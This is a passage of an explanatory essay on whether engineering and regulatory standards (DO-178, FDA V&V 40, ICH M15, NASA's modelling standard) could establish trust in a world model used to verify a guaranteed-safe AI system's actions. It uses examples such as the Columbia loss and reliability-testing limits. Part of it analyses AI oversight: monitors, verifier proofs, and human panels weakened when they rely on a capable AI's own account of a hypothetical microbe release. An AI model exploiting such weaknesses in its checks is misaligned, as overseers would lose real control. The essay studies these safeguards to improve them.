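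Aviation has a particularly clear version. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classifies failures by their worst effects and sets a tolerable probability for each class. Aircraft makers then develop the software according to a set of guidelines called DO-178. The table combines the probabilities in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) with the number of objectives in the DO-178B edition, as Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, reports them. (The current edition, DO-178C, is an update rather than a substantial revision.)

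| Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A | 66 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B | 65 |
| Major: physical distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C | 57 |
| Minor: physical discomfort | 10⁻³ | D | 28 |

The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from a rough calculation. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has 10 systems with 10 potentially catastrophic failures apiece, each of those 100 failures must be rarer than 10⁻⁹ per hour for none to be expected in the life of the fleet.

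Completing a list of 66 objectives seems to certify a failure rate of one in a billion hours. If it did, completing a maturity profile might do the same for a world model.

The standards use the severity of a failure to set the tolerable risk, and the tolerable risk to set the amount of work required. They don't infer a failure rate from the work. The FAA recommends this method for complex systems because nobody can test them exhaustively, and it describes its probabilities as aids to engineering judgement. A design that meets these probabilities provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance.

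The committee behind DO-178B looked for a way to quantify software errors, but it didn't have enough confidence in the available methods, so the document gives no guidance on error rates. *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes the passage where the committee explains this. Bishop and colleagues similarly point out that IEC 61508 doesn't address how confident anyone can be that a system achieves the failure probability set for its level.

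DO-178C leaves the argument for its objectives implicit, so Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed it in *Explicate ’78*. They found it difficult to work out why the evidence was supposed to support the conclusions. They also found that the argument depends on a separate safety process and on correct requirements for the whole aircraft system.

This dependence is much like a proof's dependence on its world model, and it matters in practice. According to Rushby, essentially all flight software failures came from faulty requirements, and none from programming errors.

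### What the aviation record supports

Rushby thinks it is a puzzle that more evidence of correctness should mean a lower failure rate, and favours a solution that Littlewood, Strigini and others developed. They call software perfect if it will never cause a safety failure, however long it runs. More checking can't make a program "more correct" in small steps, but it can raise the probability that the program is perfect. The chance of failure is then at most

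P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect).

This is the term xq again, with the software's perfection in place of the model's soundness. Regulators in different industries limit different factors. Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect, and ask for enough testing to show that it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. Aviation regulators assume that imperfect software will fail, so they require checks that make imperfection extremely unlikely.

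When Rushby wrote, nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. One could conclude that Level A work brings the probability of imperfection down to about 10⁻⁹. Rushby doubts this, because software had contributed to several serious incidents, and the programs involved had run for far fewer than 10⁹ hours. The true failure rate might be 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. If aircraft makers' extensive testing keeps the second factor below 10⁻³, then Level A may deliver a probability of imperfection of only about 10⁻⁴. (The record has since become worse. Flight-control software that relied on a faulty sensor reading contributed to two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019.)

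Rushby based this rough estimate on flight hours, incidents and testing, not on the list of objectives. The good record may also owe a lot to things outside the list, such as experienced companies, slow design changes and thorough accident investigations. A developer of world models who copied the list would not automatically have these advantages.

### Combining rigour with a record

Conservative Bayesian inference uses both kinds of evidence. An expert considers how the system was built and states a limited belief, such as 99% confidence that it fails on fewer than one demand in 2,000. The system then runs for a while without failing. Many probability distributions fit the expert's belief, and the method uses the one that makes the system look worst after the successful run. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) relates the method to robust Bayesian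 analysis, in which statisticians study how far a conclusion depends on its starting assumptions.

In symbols, the expert has confidence 1 − x that the chance of failure is below y. After n demands without a failure, Bishop and colleagues show that the worst case puts all of this confidence exactly at y, and all of the doubt at a single higher value z. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

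[y(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + z(1 − z)ⁿx] / [(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + (1 − z)ⁿx],

with z chosen to make the result as large as possible. They calculated the following values for a y of 0.0005:

| Demands without failure | 90% prior confidence | 99% prior confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10045 | 0.010495 |
| 10 | 0.004235 | 0.000852 |
| 50 | 0.001278 | 0.000573 |
| 1,000 | 0.000539 | 0.000504 |

The improvement is fast because a single success rules out the initial worst case, in which all the doubt is assigned to a system that fails every time. After 50 successes, the most damaging possibility left is a system that fails about one time in 50, and such a system would have had only about a one in three chance of succeeding 50 times in a row.

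For the grid, a demand could be an order that the verifier has approved. Suppose the world model's profile justified 99% confidence that fewer than one approved order in 2,000 overloads the line. After 50 approved orders without an overload, the operators could lower the overload risk they claim per order from about one in 95 to about one in 1,700.

That figure still depends mostly on the expert. If the profile justified only 50% confidence, the same formula would give about 0.006 after 50 orders, ten times worse. So the method shows precisely what a score would be worth, but somebody still has to work out how much confidence the score deserves.

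The bound also can't fall below y, however long the record, unless the expert gives some probability to the system never failing. Suppose the expert's confidence is 95%, of which 50 points are for a system that never fails. After 1,000 demands without failure, the bound is 0.000189, well below the original 0.0005. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, apply this idea to software simple enough to be "possibly perfect" in a particular environment. Nobody would believe that a model predicting a grid's load to the nearest megawatt could be perfect, but the idea is less far-fetched for a model that only states a range, if the range is wide enough.

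The demands in the record must also be representative of future use, and the operators must notice every failure. A thousand orders in calm weather are weak evidence about orders in a storm, and because they resemble each other, they may amount to far fewer than a thousand independent tests. The operators could learn more from the same period by counting every time the load left the model's range, whether or not the line overheated.

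Finally, a bound for the next demand isn't the best one for a whole year of demands. Bishop and colleagues left open which starting beliefs give the lowest probability that a system will survive many future demands. Salako (2025) derives worst-case probabilities of future operation without failure in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. These are more useful than a next-demand bound for a grid controller that sends an order every minute.

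### Calibrating a score

To turn a maturity profile into a value for x, researchers would have to find out how often models with that profile are unsound. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed an experiment of this kind for software standards. Good safety-critical software isn't expected to fail in service, so researchers can learn little about whether a standard works by counting failures. Rushby therefore wanted to test a theory that uses the confidence a standard gives that software has no faults to predict how long the software will run without failing.

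Assessors could score many world models before use, then record which ones observations later contradicted. If 2 out of 100 models with a certain profile proved unsound, x for a similar new model would be around 2%. To support 99% confidence, assessors would need about 300 models in a row with none proving unsound. If the true rate were 1%, a run that long would happen only about 5% of the time. For 99.9% confidence, they would need about 3,000, all followed for long enough to expose their mistakes.

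No such collection exists for the PCMM. A company that builds many similar models might assemble a smaller one, just as some software companies can predict defect rates within a product family from their own past data. But the result would apply only to models of that kind scored by assessors who agree with each other.

It might also stop applying once the scores mattered. Modellers who need a 3 to deploy a system have a reason to do whatever earns a 3, whether or not it makes the model better. An estimate of x from projects where nothing depended on the score would then be too low.

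## What evidence is required when the model alone decides and errors are catastrophic?

Regulators of medicines and medical devices expect the most rigorous evidence when a model alone decides and a mistake could kill someone. That case is the highest level on their risk scale, but they haven't fixed how much evidence it requires. A world model in guaranteed-safe AI would get the same rating, even if its mistakes could do far more harm than any one medicine.

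Under the PCMM, each project decides which scores it needs. V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), gives a method for making that decision. (V&V stands for verification and validation, both in the simulation sense.) Other documents already covered how to check a simulation, so the V&V 40 committee concentrated on how much checking a particular use requires, as it explained in an early set of ASME slides, *V&V for Computational Modeling for Medical Devices*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) extended the method in guidance issued in November 2023.

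### From a question to a level of evidence

An assessment begins with the question of interest, which is the specific question, decision or concern the model will help address. In *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024), a webinar on FDA's 2023 guidance, FDA scientist Pathmanathan asked for precise questions about the real world. Whether a device is safe is too broad, and a better question is whether a metal implant will resist fatigue fracture under the worst loads its makers anticipate.

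Next, the modellers state the context of use. They describe what they will model, how they will use the results, and what other evidence, such as laboratory tests, will help answer the question.

The next step is to rate the model risk, which is the possibility that the model will lead people to a wrong decision that causes harm. The rating combines model influence, which is the weight of the model's results relative to the other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how bad the outcome would be if the decision were wrong. Pathmanathan stressed that the consequence does not depend on the model. If an implant breaks, the patient suffers the same injury whether its makers relied on a simulation or on a test rig.

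The model risk guides how rigorous the evidence should be. For each aspect of the evidence, the team writes down a series of levels and justifies the one it has chosen. For the number of samples in a laboratory experiment, the levels might be one sample, several samples, and enough for statistical analysis. For the comparison between model and experiment, ASME proposed four levels:

1. Compare the results by eye.
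2. Calculate the differences.
3. Include the uncertainty in either the model or the experiment.
4. Include the uncertainty in both.

If the risk is medium, the team can use that to justify a middle level. The FDA panel didn't treat this as a strict rule. Donaldson, who leads a team of reviewers, expected some aspects to be above the target and others below it. Craven, another FDA scientist, pointed out that V&V 40 doesn't quantify a model's final credibility, which often depends on a justification. V&V 40, like a PCMM score, therefore can't provide x, the probability that a world model is unsound.

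### Two invented drugs

The 2023 guidance covers models built from physical laws and excludes pure machine learning. In January 2025, the FDA applied the same ideas about risk to AI in a draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. The draft covers AI models that produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs, and it includes two hypothetical cases.

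Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so every participant in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose, although the data showed that some were at low risk. For a new trial, the company proposes an AI model that predicts each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory results. Those with a low predicted risk will go home. The model alone decides who goes home, so its influence is high. The consequence of an error is also high, because someone wrongly sent home could have the reaction where proper treatment isn't available. The model risk is therefore high.

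Drug B is an injection that comes in vials holding several doses. An AI system uses images to check how full every vial is. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample of vials before releasing a batch, which makes the model's influence low and the model risk medium.

The sample is much better at catching errors that affect a whole batch than errors that affect one vial. Suppose the manufacturer measures 20 vials from a batch of 10,000. If the AI system has passed a batch in which every vial is underfilled, the measurements will almost certainly reveal it. If only one vial is underfilled, the sample has a 0.2% chance of including it. So the low rating makes sense for batch-wide errors, but the AI system still decides almost alone about any one vial. A catastrophic action by an AI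 system could be more like the single underfilled vial, an isolated error that sampling would probably miss.

The FDA's draft guidance calls for stricter performance criteria for higher-risk models but doesn't specify how much stricter. For a high-risk model, the agency may request everything on a long list, including the origin of the training data, the results on independent test data, and confidence intervals for every measure of performance. It may request more if the use calls for it. The draft takes only the concepts of question, context and risk from V&V 40, and it has no graded levels of evidence like those for physical models.

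This matters for a world model that combines physics with machine learning. At the webinar, Pathmanathan recommended separating the two parts as far as possible and assessing each with the appropriate guidance. For a power grid, that would mean one assessment for cable heating and another for the learned demand forecast.

### What M15 adds

The FDA had not finalised the draft by late August 2026. The law firm Covington's alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) still refers to it as a draft.

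The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common requirements, adopted a related guideline, M15, in January 2026. It covers computer models in drug development, including machine learning. The FDA issued it as non-binding guidance in June, with a notice titled *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026). It took effect in the European Union in July, according to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026).

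M15 uses the same two ratings but is more explicit about how to set them. If the model is the only source of support for a decision, its influence should generally be rated high. If influence and consequence have different ratings, the more important of the two may determine the model risk. Under this rule, a regulator could rate Drug B's model as high risk because of the consequence alone, although M15 wasn't written for filling vials.

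M15 also rates model impact, meaning how far the proposed use of a model departs from what regulators normally expect. Drug A would probably rate high, since sending some participants home replaces the practice of keeping everyone in hospital. Guaranteed-safe AI would probably rate high too, because regulators have no established practice of accepting a proof about a world model in place of other evidence.

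### Where a world model belongs, and where the scale stops

For the grid controller, the question of interest could be whether the load on the line will stay at or below 1,000 megawatts for the next hour if a given order goes out. The context of use is that a proof about the world model decides whether the order goes out. The verifier has no other information about the grid, so the model's influence is total.

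The evidence used to build the model, such as laboratory measurements and years of grid records, counts towards its credibility because it is a reason to trust the model. It doesn't reduce the model's influence, because nobody uses it to check the particular order.

A wrong decision could cause a regional blackout, which surely counts as a high consequence, so the grid's world model gets the same rating as Drug A's. Another AI system might propose releasing an engineered microbe to break down plastic waste. In its world model, the microbe dies out within a year, so the proof succeeds. In reality, the microbe might spread and destroy crops everywhere. The table gives the FDA's ratings for the two drugs and ratings based on the same reasoning for the two AI systems.

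| Decision | Other evidence | Influence | Worst result if wrong | Consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release a batch of Drug B | Measured sample | Low | Medication errors | High | Medium |
| Send a Drug A participant home | None | High | One life-threatening reaction | High | High |
| Send an order to the grid | None | High | Regional blackout | High | High |
| Release the microbe | None | High | Collapse of civilisation | High | High |

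The last three rows have the same rating, although the number of people harmed ranges from one to everyone alive. Once both ratings are high, a worse consequence does not raise the model risk.

A rough calculation shows how much the evidence should differ. If the people overseeing the trial would accept a one-in-1,000 chance that a participant sent home has the reaction, the expected number of victims per decision is 0.001. If a wrong decision could kill eight billion people, keeping that number at 0.001 would require the chance of a wrong decision to be no more than one in eight trillion.

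Tests could support the figure of one in 1,000 but not one in eight trillion. As with calibrating a maturity profile, one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 successes in a row. A success here is a participant whom the model rated low-risk and who didn't have the reaction. One in eight trillion would take about 24 trillion successes in a row, or about 46 million years of testing at one test a minute.

M15 rates consequence by how likely a wrong decision is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. The rating assumes that the decision was wrong, so it doesn't depend on how likely the error was. The builders of the microbe's world model therefore can't lower the rating by using their own proof to show that a disaster is improbable.

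One defence of the scale is that a "high" rating doesn't limit what regulators can demand. The FDA's draft allows for requests beyond its list, and the 2023 guidance lets companies define their own levels of evidence. Regulators could easily add a fourth rating for catastrophic consequences. Aviation regulators already set a tolerable probability for each class of failure, and this approach could in principle extend to larger losses.

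This would fix the label, but someone would still have to find evidence to match it. The top level for comparing a model with an experiment already includes the uncertainty in both, so a further level would need a different kind of evidence. V&V 40's grading method doesn't show what that evidence could be.

### The ways out

At the FDA webinar, someone asked whether a company could rely entirely on computer models in its submission for a device in the highest risk class. Donaldson replied that this was possible in theory but "a hard road to travel", and that combining models with clinical data would be easier.

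The agency's 2025 draft lists five options for a model whose credibility is too low for its risk. The company can reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence. It can test the model more rigorously or develop it with more data. It can add controls that reduce the risk (for an AI system, these might include runtime monitors and backup controllers). It can change the modelling approach. Or it can accept that the model is inadequate and revise or abandon the intended use.

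The company could realistically test Drug A's model more rigorously. Since everyone in the earlier trials stayed in hospital, it could apply the model to participants whose data was not used in development, and count how many of those the model rated low-risk had the reaction. A wrong prediction in this test would harm nobody. Grid engineers could run a similar test by having their model predict loads while human operators stay in charge.

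The required evidence is much harder to gather for an AI system that can propose almost anything. Actions that nobody has taken have no recorded outcomes, and even a small experiment may be unsafe if it involves, for example, a microbe that can spread. The checkers also have to think of the ways an action could go wrong before they can test for them. If the AI system understands microbiology much better than they do, they may not know which experiments to run.

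Narrowing the context of use is more promising. ASME suggested that a team redefine the context if it can't carry out its plan for checking the model. The company behind Drug A might use the model only for young participants with no other illness, and keep everyone else in hospital. The grid's operators might allow only orders of up to 200 megawatts in calm weather. This could work even with a very capable AI system, as long as people can state and enforce the limits.

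But it means giving up open-ended action. If an AI system may do anything it can prove to be safe, the question of interest becomes "Is this action safe?", which is hardly more precise than the question about devices that Pathmanathan considered too broad. Even if the verifier checks a precise question about each action, people can't assess the model's credibility for each one, at least for a controller that sends an order every minute. They would have to assess it in advance for every question that might arise, so they would need to know the range of those questions.

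The remaining option is to reduce the model's influence with independent evidence. This works for Drug B because measuring a vial is easy, doesn't depend on the AI system, and answers the same question before the batch goes out. For the microbe, the obvious substitute is a panel of experts who must also approve the release. If the model wrongly approves one harmful action in 1,000, and the panel misses one in ten of those, only one harmful action in 10,000 gets past both. But if the panel relies on the AI system's explanation of why the microbe will die out, it will probably make the same mistakes and add almost no protection.

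A more capable AI system makes this problem worse, because the harder its proposals are to understand, the more the panel has to rely on the system's own account of them. The model's influence would be rated medium instead of high because a human panel had joined the decision, even though the model would still in effect decide. The FDA partly anticipates this in its draft by asking companies to evaluate how well the AI model performs together with any person who takes part in the decision, not just how well it performs alone. Doing that for the panel, though, would require knowing which of the approved actions were really harmful.

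Companies would also have an incentive to get the lower rating. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a similar grid of risks in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. One axis runs from software that only provides information to software that acts autonomously, and the other covers the consequences of relying on an incorrect output. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using two axes but finds no consistent basis for placing a device on either one. It warns that if requirements jump between categories, manufacturers may design around the boundaries instead of the actual risk. The Chamber, a business lobby, has an interest in lighter requirements, but the same concern could support stricter ones.

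The discussion paper also raises a trade outside the five options. According to Covington, the FDA asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for thorough monitoring afterwards. This may be reasonable for a device whose early mistakes harm a few patients and lead to a recall, but not for the microbe, because the first mistake could be irreversible.

### The case for grading anyway

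Even so, V&V 40 has an advantage over a maturity profile alone because it starts with the model's purpose, which PCMM assessors largely disregard when they score the work. The same model of a cable could have a low risk if engineers use it to plan maintenance and a high risk if a verifier uses it to approve orders. PCMM scores carried over from the first use to the second would look the same, but a V&V 40 assessment would have to start again with a new question and a new context.

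The method also makes developers write down things they might prefer to leave vague, because under M15 they are expected to justify every rating. A company that claims its model has low influence has to name the other evidence it relies on, and a reviewer can then ask whether that evidence is independent. The developers of a guaranteed-safe AI system would likewise have to state that the world model is the only check on a proposed action before the system carries it out.

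Finally, an assessment can end in a refusal. M15's last step is to judge whether the model's results count as evidence for the question, and the FDA's draft includes rejecting the proposed use among its outcomes. The refusal may also come early, since the FDA encourages companies to discuss the question, the context, the risk and the planned tests before they carry them out. The developers of an open-ended AI system might discover at this stage that they can't say what they want to use the world model for, or can't name a strict enough test.

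## Can validation data speak for conditions that were never tested?

People can use validation data to predict what happens in untested conditions only if they have reason to think the same processes will operate there. A high maturity score may record that the modellers had such a reason, but it can't substitute for one.

Oberkampf and colleagues found that people often use the word "validation" for three different tasks. The engineers of a power grid might first compare their model's output with recorded loads and find that it was never wrong by more than 10 megawatts. They might then estimate how wrong the model could be in a storm unlike any on record. Finally, they would decide whether an error of that size is acceptable, given that the proof left a margin of only 20 megawatts on the line. Oberkampf and colleagues reserve "validation" for the comparison with records. They call the storm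 estimate "prediction", which they define as foretelling a system's response in conditions where nobody has validated the model.

The PCMM doesn't score whether a model's error is acceptable, but it describes two ways for a project to conclude that it is. Either the estimated error is small enough in all the conditions of use, or the project narrows those conditions until it is.

### Two domains on one chart

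Suppose only wind speed and temperature affect how much the load on a line can swing within an hour. The engineers plot each hour of their records as a point on a chart of wind speed against temperature. The validation domain is the region these points fill, and the application domain is the region where the AI controller will have to work.

The records include winds of up to 110 km/h and temperatures down to −10°C, but all the strong winds came in mild autumn weather, and all the hard frosts were calm. A storm at −10°C is within both recorded ranges, but no test came close to that combination, so the model would be extrapolating beyond the tested points. A reviewer who checked the two ranges separately would think that it was interpolating, which means predicting between tested points.

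The share of combinations left untested grows with the number of variables. If the records cover 90% of the range of each of 20 variables, they cover at most 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the possible combinations. This figure overstates the problem for everyday use, because most of the missing combinations hardly ever occur, but it may not for an AI system that searches for unusual actions.

Interpolation can fail too. Many wind turbines shut down at around 90 km/h to prevent damage. Suppose engineers have records at 80 km/h, when the turbines ran at full power, and at 110 km/h, when they had stopped. A smooth curve between these points would put the turbines at half power at 95 km/h, although they would already have stopped. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that software has many such jumps. Software usually fails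 because of particular combinations of events rather than because some identifiable stress becomes too great, so engineers can't assume that it will behave similarly in similar conditions.

### Why a top score can't cover the winter storm

A PCMM validation score of 3 requires integral tests whose conditions, hardware and interacting physics are very similar to the application's. Nobody has any data from a storm at −10°C, so an honest assessor can't give the model a 3 for use in those conditions. Comparisons in conditions that aren't directly relevant to the application fit the description of level 1.

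The same model might deserve a 3 for use in calm weather, but that score applies only to that use. If the developers of a guaranteed-safe AI system have the world model assessed for untested conditions, its validation score will be low, and any high score they quote will be for a different use.

They could reply that "very similar" leaves some room for judgement. This is fair for small steps, since few engineers would worry about a wind of 112 km/h when the records stop at 110. For larger steps, the assessor has to know which differences matter, which is part of what the missing tests would have shown.

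The PCMM allows for extrapolation in its other elements. Level 3 for physics fidelity requires a "sound physical basis for extrapolation", meaning well-understood and well-accepted physical principles. Level 3 for uncertainty quantification requires a detailed study of the uncertainty that extrapolation adds. So a model for winter storms could in principle score [3, 3, 3, 3, 1, 3]. The physical basis wouldn't raise the validation score of 1, but it might be a good reason to rely on the model anyway.

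### When the physics carries over

Engineers have a sound physical basis for predicting how a cable heats. At a fixed voltage, the heat produced in the line grows with the square of the load, so going from 700 to 1,000 megawatts roughly doubles it. Engineers can measure this on a short length of cable in a laboratory and apply the result to a line that has never carried 1,000 megawatts. They also know the temperatures at which the metal begins to sag or soften and the simple formula is no longer enough.

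The James Webb Space Telescope is a harder case. Babula, Bertch and colleagues explain in *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations* that engineers couldn't truly test many of its requirements on the ground because of gravity, the extreme cold it would work in, and its size. To predict how much vibrations from onboard machinery would blur its images, the engineers used a linear model, in which twice the force produces twice the movement. Reviewers accepted this because isolators would keep the movements to a few thousandths of a millimetre or less in a structure tens of metres across, and because the joints were so tightly loaded that their surfaces wouldn't stick and slip.

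The engineers therefore designed the telescope so that simple physics would apply to it. They also planned much of the test programme to validate the models, and a second team at NASA built its own models to check the contractor's. The telescope has worked in space since 2022, which is good evidence that careful people can extrapolate successfully, at least when they control the design of the system.

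No accepted law predicts how much electricity millions of people will use when a storm hits during a hard frost, so the builders of the world model would have to fit a forecast to past data. Oberkampf and colleagues write that such purely empirical models should not be used beyond the range of the data they were fitted to. So the world model has a physical basis for the heating of the line, but not for the 80-megawatt limit on swings.

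Even if a model's physics is good, a new process may begin outside the validation domain, such as ice building up on the line or the turbines shutting down. Experiments within the domain can confirm that a law holds there, but they can't rule out such processes. Reviewers have to rule them out using what they know about other systems, and they may miss some.

### Crater and the loss of *Columbia*

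In January 2003, 82 seconds after the launch of the space shuttle *Columbia*, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and struck its left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers had to estimate the damage. For the heat-resistant tiles under the wing they used a model called Crater, which is a single formula for how deep a projectile will penetrate:

p = 0.0195 (L/d)^0.45 d ρ_P^0.27 (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S_T^(1/4) ρ_T^(1/6)).

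Here L, d and ρ_P are the projectile's length, diameter and density, and V is its speed at right angles to the surface. V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, S_T and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density, and 0.0195 is an empirical constant. The formula is based on one that Apollo engineers developed in 1966 for tiny meteoroids.

Engineers had tested Crater with projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches. The foam's estimated volume in the initial analysis was 1,200 cubic inches (about 20 litres), 400 times that of the largest projectile tested. The foam's speed, density and proportions were all within the formula's stated limits, but its 6-inch diameter was three times the maximum.

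Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the aluminium beneath them to extreme heat during re-entry. The engineers discounted the prediction for two reasons. In the tests with small projectiles, Crater had predicted deeper damage than occurred, so they considered it conservative. The formula also left out the tiles' lower layer, which is denser and much stronger.

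The argument about the lower layer was at least physical. The argument from the tests was much weaker, because it assumed that Crater would still err on the safe side for a projectile 400 times larger. The tests had validated Crater's conservatism, like its predictions, only for small debris.

The foam actually hit the wing's leading edge, which was made of reinforced carbon panels. The analysts assessed these panels with a similar formula, which engineers had calibrated in 1984 with pieces of ice less than four inches long. It predicted that the panels would break if debris struck them at more than 15 degrees, and in one of the analysts' scenarios the debris struck a panel at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, they judged that the panel would survive. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this, but nobody analyzed the panels further, and the managers never received a full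 account of the assumptions.

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on re-entry in 2003, killing its crew of seven. That July, investigators fired a 0.76 kg piece of foam at a panel taken from another shuttle. The aviation journalist Warwick reported that the foam made a hole 40 centimetres square and that the damage surprised the testers.

The investigators concluded that Crater and NASA's other tools were inadequate for evaluating debris damage. Their findings, which Spaceflight Now published, also show that NASA had relied on extrapolation to certify the shuttle's bolt catchers, which catch parts of the bolts that release the booster rockets. NASA had tested only similar but not identical catchers. The investigators had a few catchers tested in the configuration used in flight, and these lacked the required margin of safety.

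The Crater case is partly an argument for guaranteed-safe AI. Both formulas gave the alarming answer, and people overruled them. A verifier that relied on the same formulas would not have certified a safe re-entry. But the formulas could as easily have given a falsely reassuring answer, since nobody had tested them at that scale. And if the modellers had first adjusted Crater to make it more accurate on the small-projectile tests, the warning might have disappeared before any verifier could act on it.

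### From the accident to a standard

The accident led to NASA's modelling standard through a January 2004 report that applied the lessons of *Columbia* to the rest of the agency. Among other actions, the report recommended developing a standard for how people build, document and operate models. According to Babula and colleagues, work began in May 2005, an interim version followed in late 2006, and NASA issued the permanent standard in July 2008. NASA's chief engineer requested the credibility scale in 2006, which the 2004 report hadn't recommended, for critical decisions that affect human safety or mission success.

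The 2008 standard also required analysts to report any explicit caveats to the decision maker, such as a use of the model that violated its assumptions. For *Columbia*, such a caveat might have been more useful than any score, because a manager who read "we have tested this formula only on debris 400 times smaller" would have known what to ask next.

A verifier can't weigh a caveat in this way, because its proof either succeeds or fails. The developers would have to turn the caveat into a formal condition, such as allowing the controller to rely on the proof only when the wind and temperature lie in a region the records cover. This would stop the controller from relying on the proof during the winter storm, but not when conditions differ in a variable that nobody thought to include.

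### How much testing would be enough?

Suppose the engineers could somehow test in every relevant condition. The number of trials would still be a problem. The 3,000 successes needed to support a failure rate of one in 1,000 are a case of a general rule. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

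(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

Claiming a failure rate below one in a billion would require about three billion trials without a failure. At one order a minute, the grid would take about 5,700 years to complete them.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a flight system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. If the system just meets this requirement, testing one copy until it fails would take 1.1 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years to produce the first failure.

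These figures assume that the trials resemble future use. If a share s of future orders will fall in untested conditions, and the engineers can assume nothing about those, the bound becomes

P(failure) ≤ (1 − s)(3/n) + s.

After three million successful trials, 3/n is one in a million. But if s, the share of orders that will go out in untested conditions, is one in 1,000, the bound is about one in 1,000, and three billion trials would hardly improve it. More data from calm days can't reduce s. This share is also hard to know in advance if an AI system chooses the orders.

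#### Starting from strong beliefs

Littlewood and Strigini asked what a person should believe about a system after a long run without failure. If an observer starts with no opinion and sees the system run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). The system therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again, so the observer must see a billion hours without failure before there is an even chance of a billion more.

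Strong prior beliefs shorten the test, but most of the final confidence then comes from those beliefs, as in conservative Bayesian inference. In one example, an observer tests a system for only 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. The observer essentially has to believe this before the test begins.

A high maturity profile gives only limited support for such a belief, because even a good development method needs a long record of success to justify high confidence in its next product. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, and the observer again started with no opinion, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a team whose ten previous world models all proved sound, that probability is 11/12, or about 92%. Even this figure assumes that the new model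 is the same kind of thing as the old ones, which is doubtful if it has to work in conditions where none of them was used.

#### Shortcuts

Butler and Finelli show how engineers can overrate a system that combines several programs, which vote on each output, to reach a very low failure rate. Suppose three programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, at least two will fail together only about three times in ten billion hours. If shared mistakes instead cause joint failures once in ten million hours, testers could run the system for 100 years and probably see none. If they then concluded that the failures were independent, they would overrate the system's reliability by a factor of about 300.

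Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. So agreement among several world models in calm weather is poor evidence that they would make different mistakes in a winter storm.

Faster computers help with some of this. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject and accepted that engineers could now run very extensive software tests in simulation. But then people have to trust the simulated environment and the method for judging whether each output is correct. A world model's outputs can be judged only by comparing them with the real world, which can't be sped up. A billion comparisons with another simulator would show only that the two models agree.

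For Littlewood and Strigini, the lowest failure rate anyone can justify claiming depends on the system, the evidence and the state of knowledge. A simple device with a long record could support a much stronger claim than a new model of a national grid. They also complained that readers credited them with a fixed limit, such as a failure rate of one in 10,000.

Butler concluded on a NASA web page that developers of life-critical systems have no choice but to use formal methods, which include mathematical proof, because a failure rate of one in a billion is too low to measure. The case for guaranteed-safe AI is similar. But Littlewood and Strigini had already noted that proofs apply only to a formal description of a product and its environment. The world model would therefore still need testing. Similarly, for simulation, Babuška and Oden (2006) think in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*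 that people can check with high confidence that a computer solves its equations correctly, and that validation is the major bottleneck.

### Can anyone validate a model of an open system?

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argue that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system, however much data they have. (By "verify" they mean showing that the model is true, which differs from both the simulation sense and the AI-safety sense.)

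One of their reasons is that natural systems are never closed. Influences from outside the model can always affect what happens, and nobody can observe all of them. Another is that different models can produce the same results. For example, high demand on winter evenings might come from the cold in one grid model and from the dark in another. Both could match the records perfectly, but their predictions for a cold, bright morning would differ.

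It is also a logical error, called affirming the consequent, to infer that a model is right because its prediction came true. A wrong model can also make a true prediction. Oreskes and colleagues conclude that agreement with observations can only partly confirm a model, and that models are mainly useful as aids to thought.

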